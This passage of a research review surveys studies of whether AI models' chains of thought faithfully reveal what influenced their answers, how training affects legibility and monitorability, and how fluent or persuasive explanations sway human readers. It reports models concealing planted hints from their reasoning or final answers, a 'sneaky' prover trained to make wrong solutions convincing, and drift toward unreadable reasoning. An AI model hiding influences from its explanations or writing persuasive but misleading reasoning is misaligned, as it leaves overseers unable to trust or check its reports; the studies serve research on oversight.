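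Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, they put the correct option in the same position in every multiple-choice example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

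Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time overall and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of openness.

Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, the newest of them from early 2026, on 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases a hint changed the answer, and the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of these. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relationship to size. The type of hint made a large difference:

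| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

A duty officer's suspicion most resembles the professor's opinion, which is among the influences that the models reported least.

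These rates are not good evidence of progress, although they are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An alternative method accepted any chain of thought that contained certain keywords and sent only the rest to a panel of models. It raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%.

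Young also searched for keywords separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer that a user would see. Mentions of the hint appeared in the chain of thought about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only about 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. This may be the most important result for the analyst, who usually cannot see the raw chain of thought and could miss an influence that the model mentioned only there.

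*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which includes the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares how often models give in to a user's wrong opinion in their reasoning and in their answers. The average gap in single exchanges is only 1.39 percentage points, which seems more reassuring, but it measures whether the reasoning and the answer agree. A model that adopted the user's opinion and invented a technical argument for it in both places would count as faithful, though it would fail a planted-hint test for not mentioning the user.

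Even an explanation that acknowledges a hint may contain little real reasoning. Du and colleagues gave 100 online anecdotes about personal conflicts to Qwen3-1.7B and asked it whether the author of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. Adding a line that said an expert thought the author was not in the wrong often determined the answer before the model began to write. Only 15% of responses then contained a consequential step, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time.

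### Unfaithful or merely incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. Every readable account leaves something out, and in their view one that omits the hint can still accurately describe part of the model's reasoning.

A planted-hint test on three small models classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. In one of the further tests on the explanations that had failed, replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. So in those cases the text had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

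Zaman and Srivastava also separated the two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly from the prompt, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. They mixed prompts and chains from runs with and without the hint, and measured the probability p of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

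The model wrote the old chain without the hint and the new chain with the hint. Suppose, as an invented example, that it gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 with the old chain and no hint, 0.40 with the old chain and the hint, and 0.35 with the new chain and no hint. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.25. In the experiments with a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significant for all three models and all three sets of questions. The new chains therefore passed on part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

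This shows that a chain of thought can influence a decision, rather than only justify it afterwards. That should only partly reassure a reader. If the duty officer's note makes the agent focus on suspicious details and ignore innocent ones, those details do lead to the flag, but the analyst still cannot see why the agent chose them.

Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses to each question to find out whether the models could mention the hint at all. One model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 explanations about 90% of the time, while the other two did so less than 50% of the time. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more responses hardly helped. An analyst normally reads only one explanation, so she may not learn about the hint even if another sample would have mentioned it.

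Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions of a hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests that alter the model or its text using only explanations with no hint-related words, and their conclusions did not change.

### Predicting the next decision

An explanation should also help its reader predict what the agent will do in a similar case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test of this. A predictor is given a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the model will answer the new one. It then predicts again after also being given the model's explanation. The predictor can be a person, as in part of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), but it is often another language model.

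Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. A negative gain would mean the explanations misled the predictors.

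Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two facts. Most cases asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person described by a few facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. So the explanations seem to contain information about the particular model, not just general knowledge of the subject.

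However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

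Good predictions show that an explanation contains useful information about the model's behaviour in nearby cases, but not that the stated reason was the real one. As with the stand-in decision tree, a predictor could use an explanation that cites a ship's stop to predict every flag, even if the agent responds only to the ship's owner, as long as the two always occur together. Bad predictions are also ambiguous, because the predictor may have misread an accurate explanation.

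The positive result may also depend on the cases being simple and structured. *Would this change your answer?* reports a similar test on unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five predictors. Extra training made the explanations more specific about what would have changed the model's behaviour, but these explanations were often wrong and misled the predictors. An agent's work is usually more like these open-ended prompts than a form with a few fields.

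### Reasoning that the model has to write down

A chain of thought may be useful even if it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, but explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. As with Wick and Thompson's reconstructed explanations, a doctor could use the explanation to verify the diagnosis but would not see an error in how the model reached it.

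This defence is stronger for hard tasks. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, those results have to appear in the text in some form. Some evidence supports this. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that chains of thought affect answers more when a problem requires more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that altering the chain of thought tends to matter more in languages with less training text, where a model may be less able to answer without it.

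The most direct test is in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. Simple clues stated the answer, as in earlier studies, while harder ones required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. For each clue, METR tested whether the model could work it out without writing anything.

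When models had to write out their reasoning to use a clue, they almost always showed the main steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three of 21,272 such runs in which a model plausibly did neither. Models mentioned clues much less reliably when they could use them without writing out their reasoning.

METR's standard was fairly generous, though. A chain of thought passed if it contained every major step, even if it misrepresented where the information came from. In METR's example, a model that claims to have learned in a dream which numbers to multiply would pass because it shows the calculation. An expert would see the arithmetic but be misled about its source. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them in more than 85% of runs.

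METR then tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue without seeing the clue. OpenAI's model o3 read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that had not. It did almost as well with simple clues that the chain of thought did not acknowledge, presumably because a correct answer without a proper solution looks suspicious. But METR had instructed o3 to look for clue use and had refined those instructions on earlier examples, while an expert reading an explanation may not be looking for any particular influence.

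Writing can also help a model for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. So even if a model needs to write something, it may not need the particular argument it wrote. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

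For the ship-watching agent, the defence works best for long calculations, such as reconstructing a ship's route from hundreds of position reports. If the agent needs written intermediate results to do this, the analyst has good reason to believe that the ones she sees were part of the work. But going from "no fault on file" to "the crew switched the transponder off" takes a single step, which a language model could make without writing it down. The duty officer's opinion could also sway the model without appearing in the text.

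## What training does to readable reasoning

An agent's training partly determines whether it writes down the steps it relies on. Reasoning models now learn largely through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, software checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that preceded correct answers. The software doesn't check the reasoning, so nothing in this process rewards clear writing.

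Developers who want readable or faithful reasoning have to encourage it in some other way, which might reduce accuracy. Readability and faithfulness might also conflict, as Herman expected.

### Three ways to measure readability

Formulas that count syllables are of little use here, since a chain of thought can use short words and still make no sense. A language model can rate the text instead. The rubric in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, runs from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. When the researchers garbled good chains of thought, the ratings fell to half the maximum or less. But all five models tested scored above 97% on hard problems they had solved, so the rubric can detect a breakdown but hardly separates one working model from another.

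A second approach is to measure features that tire a reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured length, the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, and how often the reasoning reverses direction. A chain of thought containing only "the answer is 5" would score perfectly on all three without showing any reasoning.

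A third approach, also theirs, is *transfer utility*, which tests whether the text contains enough to work with. A weaker model receives the first 2% of a chain of thought, then the first 4%, and so on up to the whole text, and each time tries to finish the problem. The score is its average accuracy:

transfer utility = (1 ÷ n) · Σ μ(x)

Here μ(x) is the weaker model's accuracy when it has seen the first x% of the text, and n is the number of lengths tried. In an invented example with four lengths, a text scores 50% if the weaker model's accuracy rises steadily from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%, but 35% if accuracy stays at 20% until the last line reveals the answer. A text that reveals the answer in its first line would also score well, so the researchers separately measured how evenly accuracy improves across the text.

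### Accurate models and weaker readers

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The weaker readers were two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated transfer utility only on problems that all 12 models had solved. Five of the models show how differently the measures can rank the same text (1 is best):

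| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility | Least repetition | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 1st | 4th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 11th | 10th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 8th | 11th |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd | 7th | 12th |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7th | 3rd | 1st |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and scored 99.7% on Google DeepMind's rubric, but it came second to last on transfer utility. Its sentences are clear, but it seems to skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Longer texts generally transferred better (a correlation of 0.68), so shortening a chain of thought to make it more readable may remove steps that readers need to follow it.

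Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that current training produces text that works for strong models but that weaker ones can't follow. The evidence for a general conflict between the two measures is weaker than that correlation suggests. The overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, and Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 do well on both. The models also differ in size, training data and many other respects, so comparing them cannot show what a given kind of training does to one model.

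The study used no human readers, and a weak model is a questionable substitute for a domain expert. When the researchers had small models judge whether whole solutions were correct, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms in mathematics. In graduate-level science, the association disappeared once they accounted for length, probably because the small models lacked the scientific facts they needed. A specialist has those facts and may need fewer steps spelled out.

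### Prover-verifier games and the "legibility tax"

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI made the first direct measurement of how training can make a model's reasoning harder to read. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

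To prevent this, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

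As the verifier gets better at catching mistakes, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a careful but less capable reader can check. People benefited too. By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions as reliably as the original model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than at the start. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

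The 45-second time limit probably exaggerated the difference in readability, because nobody can check a long solution that quickly, however well written it is. A mathematician with a few hours might have been able to. The experiment also didn't test faithfulness, because Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that a reader could verify, regardless of how the model had reached them.

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. They trained the first, the solver, only for correct answers. The second, the translator, rewrites each solution into a form that a small verifier can check. With small models on similar problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game was right 22.3% of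 the time. Kim and Lee note that their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result. They did not test the translations on people.

They call the translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. The summary of the *Corrin Bay* log would pass this test because it reaches the same conclusion as the log, even though it leaves out the inference behind it. Separating solving from translating protects accuracy, but it makes the readable text a post-hoc explanation whose steps could be quite different from the solver's.

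### Language drift

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) examines *language drift*, in which a model's writing moves away from ordinary language. Mild drift produces sentences such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. More serious drift changes what words refer to. One model that Sullivan and Koller trained confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Gibberish is obvious, but an expert might not notice that a familiar word has changed meaning.

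They define drift as the average divergence between human language and the model's output:

LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

For a question x, P is the probability that people would write each possible chain of thought and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E averages it over questions. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems under simplifying assumptions:

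- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers sets no limit on drift.
- Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked examples, does set a limit.
- Whatever limit a developer puts on drift, some model beyond that limit can earn a higher expected reward.

Sullivan and Koller conclude from their third theorem that developers at the frontier cannot make chains of thought easier to monitor without harming performance. This goes further than the proof, because they define drift to include the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose that some people miscalculate 17 × 24 as 398. A model that explains the calculation in plain English and almost never gives 398 has diverged from human behaviour, and the divergence grows without limit as the model's chance of making that mistake approaches zero. The theorem holds in this case, but the reasoning is still easy to read. Sullivan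 and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people usually get wrong, better answers would require either new reasoning or old words with new meanings. They say they have not established how much drift a given gain in accuracy requires, and they did not test this theorem experimentally.

Their experiments address the other two. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised examples. Three other small models then saw part of each chain of thought, without the question, and predicted the final answer of the model that wrote it. The last column below adds up the difference in correct predictions over texts of increasing length, between versions with similar accuracy. A negative number means the text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

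| Model | Best accuracy, reinforcement learning | Best accuracy, supervised | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma could solve very few. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on three models that also differ in other ways.

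The table also has no example of drift improving accuracy. The two models that drifted were less accurate than their supervised versions, and the model that gained most from reinforcement learning did not drift. Better evidence of a tradeoff comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers found that a penalty for mixing languages improved readability but reduced performance.

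Separate training runs of Llama and Gemma also diverged, so models trained the same way had trouble reading one another's output. If larger agents behave similarly, an analyst who has learned to read one version's log might have to relearn how after the next update.

### Rewarding text that others can continue

If nothing in training rewards clarity, developers can add a reward for it without defining clarity. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a weaker model took over at random points while a stronger one was writing a solution. The pair earned reward only if they reached the right answer, so the stronger model had to write in a way that its partner could continue. At first, the stronger model used a special notation for arithmetic that the weaker model didn't use, but the share of solutions containing it fell from 99% to 0% within 20 training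 updates. The stronger model stayed more accurate than its partner, but it may still have lost some accuracy.

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested another method. They cut off a model's reasoning at a random point and gave the model extra reward if a smaller model could complete the reasoning correctly. Accuracy was higher than with training for correct answers alone, at 77.0% versus 76.2% on one set of mathematics problems and 14.8% versus 11.6% on a harder one. A reward for reasoning that others can use therefore did not have to reduce accuracy, though the researchers did not ask whether people found the text easier to read.

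Neither experiment tested faithfulness. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, a paper from February, measured all three properties. Their method, REMUL, trains one model, the speaker, with the help of three others, the listeners:

1. The speaker writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. Software cuts the chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
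3. Each listener continues all three partial texts and gives its own answer, without seeing the speaker's.
4. The speaker earns a point for each of these nine answers that matches its own, whether or not it is correct.
5. The speaker does this several times for each question, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.
6. In a separate stage, the speaker learns to give correct answers. This stage adjusts a small set of added weights and counts errors only in the answer, so that it does not directly rewrite the reasoning.

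The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested it on four other sets. They tested faithfulness partly by planting a hint and counting how often the model credited it for a changed answer. For readability, another language model applied Google DeepMind's rubric. Averaged over the four sets, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Hint credited | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
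| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2% |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1% |

Training for correct answers alone made the model more accurate but less readable and less likely to credit the hint. Training with the listeners alone did the opposite. Training on the sum of the two rewards left the model less accurate and less likely to credit the hint than it was at the start. REMUL's separate stages improved accuracy, readability and how often the model credited the hint. The speaker also wrote slightly shorter texts on three of the four question sets and changed direction less often.

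In the other faithfulness tests, the model needed more of its chain of thought to reach the right answer after REMUL than before, and mistakes inserted into the text affected its answers more. These results suggest that the speaker did not announce its answer in the first few lines, which would have earned it the full reward because every listener would have copied the answer.

The gains are small, however. On one of the four sets, which has only 120 questions, REMUL's two-point improvement in accuracy amounts to two or three questions. Sivakumaran and colleagues also searched for certain words to detect whether a model credited the hint, a method that can overstate how often models admit an influence.

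In a further experiment, they trained with REMUL on questions like those in one of the tests. Accuracy on that test rose from 75.3% to 83.0%, but the model credited the hint slightly less often than before any training. An agent trained on a coast guard's own cases might likewise get better at the job without revealing more of its reasons.

### Text that teaches models and text that people like

Developers also train smaller models on chains of thought written by larger ones. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked whether the texts that work best for this are also the ones people find easiest to follow. Their questions gave a list of dated facts about a person and asked, for example, who else had employed that person during a certain job. They compared four kinds of text:

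- the long chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1;
- short summaries of these, written by GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from them;
- two-step solutions built by a simple program, which named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact.

DeepSeek-R1's own text produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, and the program's solutions generally produced the least accurate. One hundred people recruited online then rated the texts from 1 to 5, with each person seeing five examples of a single kind.

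| Average rating | DeepSeek-R1 | Summary | Explanation | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next step | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

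(The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 4.82 look like averages.) The text that was most useful for training got the worst ratings from readers on every question. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should not tailor chains of thought to users and should give them separate explanations instead.

The experiment compares teaching materials that differed in length and detail as well as readability, so it does not show that making a model's reasoning more readable would make that model less accurate. It also provides little evidence about faithfulness. Text that a program had assembled from the list of facts got people's highest ratings for explaining the model's conclusion, but such ratings measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

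A related experiment is a reason to be careful with readable text from models trained this way. Bhambri and colleagues trained small models on examples that paired correct answers with deliberately wrong reasoning. On the questions about dates, Qwen3-1.7B then answered 63.9% correctly, compared with 52.9% after training on correct reasoning. For some other models and questions, training on correct reasoning gave better results. In one case, a Llama model correctly named a museum in Armenia after short, readable reasoning about a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, which had nothing to do with the question.

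### Which conflicts researchers have measured

The conflict between accuracy and readability has the best support. In OpenAI's experiment, rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder for people to check, and in the REMUL study it lowered readability ratings. The size of the trade-off depends on the method, though, and Lee and colleagues found none. The claim that some trade-off is unavoidable is still an assumption, because the theorem behind it does not separate strange reasoning from better answers.

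In the REMUL study, training for either accuracy or faithfulness also reduced the other, though training for them in separate stages removed most of the conflict. This is one study of two mid-sized models, and it tested faithfulness only indirectly.

The conflict Herman described, between faithfulness and what suits the reader, is the least tested of the three. In the REMUL study the two rose together, but the listeners rewarded text they could continue rather than text people liked. Pressure to make a text look good can make it less informative. To find out how much this matters for experts, researchers would have to train a model on specialists' ratings and then check whether its explanations still included what had influenced its answers. None of these studies did that, and their readers were language models, contractors in a hurry or members of the public.

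## Testing what fluent wording does to readers

Several experiments have shown people different explanations of the same kind of AI answer and compared what they did next. Most participants were students, high-school graduates or people recruited online, rather than experts in the subject. The AI gave single answers or predictions, so it was not an agent in the full sense. The results mainly show how wording affects readers who have little besides the explanation to judge the answer by, and specialists might react differently.

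### Why one score is not enough

Researchers can measure whether readers liked an explanation, how confident they felt, how often they decided correctly, and how often they caught the AI's mistakes. A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

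Even accuracy can mislead. Suppose that the ship-watching agent flags 100 ships, 80 of them correctly, and that two groups of analysts read different explanations of the flags:

| | Plain text | Smoother text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 77 |

If the coast guard measured only accuracy, it would choose the smoother text, even though analysts who read it hardly ever stop a pointless patrol. They make more correct decisions only because they defer more often to an agent that is usually right. They accept 95% of flags and the other analysts accept 80%, in both cases regardless of whether the flag is correct. If half the flags were wrong, both groups would be right half the time. An experiment therefore has to count responses to right and wrong answers separately.

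Readers' confidence also needs to be measured separately for their right and wrong judgments. Confidence is useful if people feel surer when they are right than when they are wrong, but an explanation that makes them surer of everything makes their mistakes harder to notice.

### What readers prefer and what they catch

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, directly compared readers' preferences with their ability to detect errors. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, trivia and logic problems in six formats, such as reasoning step by step, writing a plan before carrying it out, or splitting the problem into smaller questions. They kept only the problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted a single error, a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts.

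Fifty people from the researchers' university looked for the errors and later chose the format they found most helpful overall. In the table, "doubted" means a participant either pointed to a faulty step or could not tell whether there was one.

| Format | Votes | Faulty texts doubted | Error located | Correct texts doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
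| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Reusable template, filled in | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |

The other five participants saw no difference between the formats.

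Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller questions but check better with plain steps. The figures support this only in part. Participants doubted nearly all the faulty texts in every format, and the rate was lowest for plain steps. Plain steps did help readers locate the error, but the advantage was large only over some formats. Readers located 21 of 24 errors in plain steps but only half of those in plans. The difference in false alarms between plain steps and plans is only three texts, which could easily be chance, although the percentages look very different. The paper reports no significance tests for these results.

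The preference is also slight, since plain steps got as many votes as smaller questions and only two fewer than plans. The gap was wider when people were asked which format made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. Sixteen chose plans, fifteen chose smaller questions and four chose plain steps. People's confidence in judging a format was therefore a poor guide to which format they judged best.

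The design leaves some doubt about the comparison between formats. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, so someone who had just read a correct version could use it to spot the error in the next. The planted errors in trivia questions also appeared in only two of the formats. Every error was visible in the text, so the experiment didn't test whether readers notice a missing inference, which is the fault in the summary of the *Corrin Bay* log.

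Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.26 for plans and 0.19 for smaller questions, so laying out the structure did not help readers agree on what mattered. Du and colleagues had found that language models are poor at identifying consequential steps from the text alone, and these readers may have had the same difficulty.

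### Accepting more answers or judging them better

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment of whether an answer was right.

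The study had five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
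|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The last column shows that readers' sense of understanding can be a poor guide to whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The one-sided argument scored highest, although a separate model wrote it without seeing any of the reasoning behind the answer. The chain of thought, which came from the model that produced the answer, scored lowest.

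According to the paper's abstract, chains of thought and post-hoc explanations both lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong, but the table doesn't support this for chains of thought. People who saw a chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. With the one-sided argument, acceptance of wrong answers was about four points higher than with no explanation, but the groups were too small to establish a difference of that size.

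Readers who saw arguments for and against did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones than readers who saw only the answer. In the paper's main statistical analysis, they made significantly more correct judgements than the answer-only group (p = .032). Readers who saw the one-sided argument had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer as those who saw both sides (p = .017). The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 54.2% with only the answer to 46.9% with both sides, but this drop was not significant (p = .156).

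The opposing arguments were not always real objections. For one integral that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, the opposing argument listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without claiming that the solution contained any. A mathematician would dismiss that at once, but a weaker student might not. For the *Corrin Bay*, a useful opposing argument would be that reception often fails in bad weather. A language model could produce it only if it knew about the coast or had good general knowledge of radio.

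Before seeing each answer, participants also reported whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer immediately are the closest this study has to experts, and they had to give their own answer first. They judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation, 79.2% with the summary and 61.5% with the arguments for and against. People who said they could not solve the problem were least accurate with no explanation (46.7%) and most accurate with the chain of thought (58.9%). The comparisons for the first group rest on few responses, and the paper does not test them for significance, but they suggest that an explanation that helps a novice may be useless or distracting to someone who can already work out the answer.

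Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the wording more deliberately. They recruited 320 people online to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction from GPT-4o. Three-quarters of them also saw an explanation in one of three styles:

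- **Neutral.** The prompt simply asked for an explanation.
- **Persuasive.** The prompt asked for a brief explanation in a persuasive style.
- **Extreme.** The prompt asked for a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies".

For a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week, the neutral text listed her job, degree and investment gains as signs of a high income, but noted that her hours were short. The extreme text began by addressing "ladies and gentlemen", described her as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph", and presented the short hours as a strategic choice.

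Contrary to the researchers' prediction, more persuasive text did not make people follow the AI more often or decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = .03), but the increase with the persuasive text was not significant, and the extreme text had even less effect. Readers may have found the extreme version too obviously manipulative to believe.

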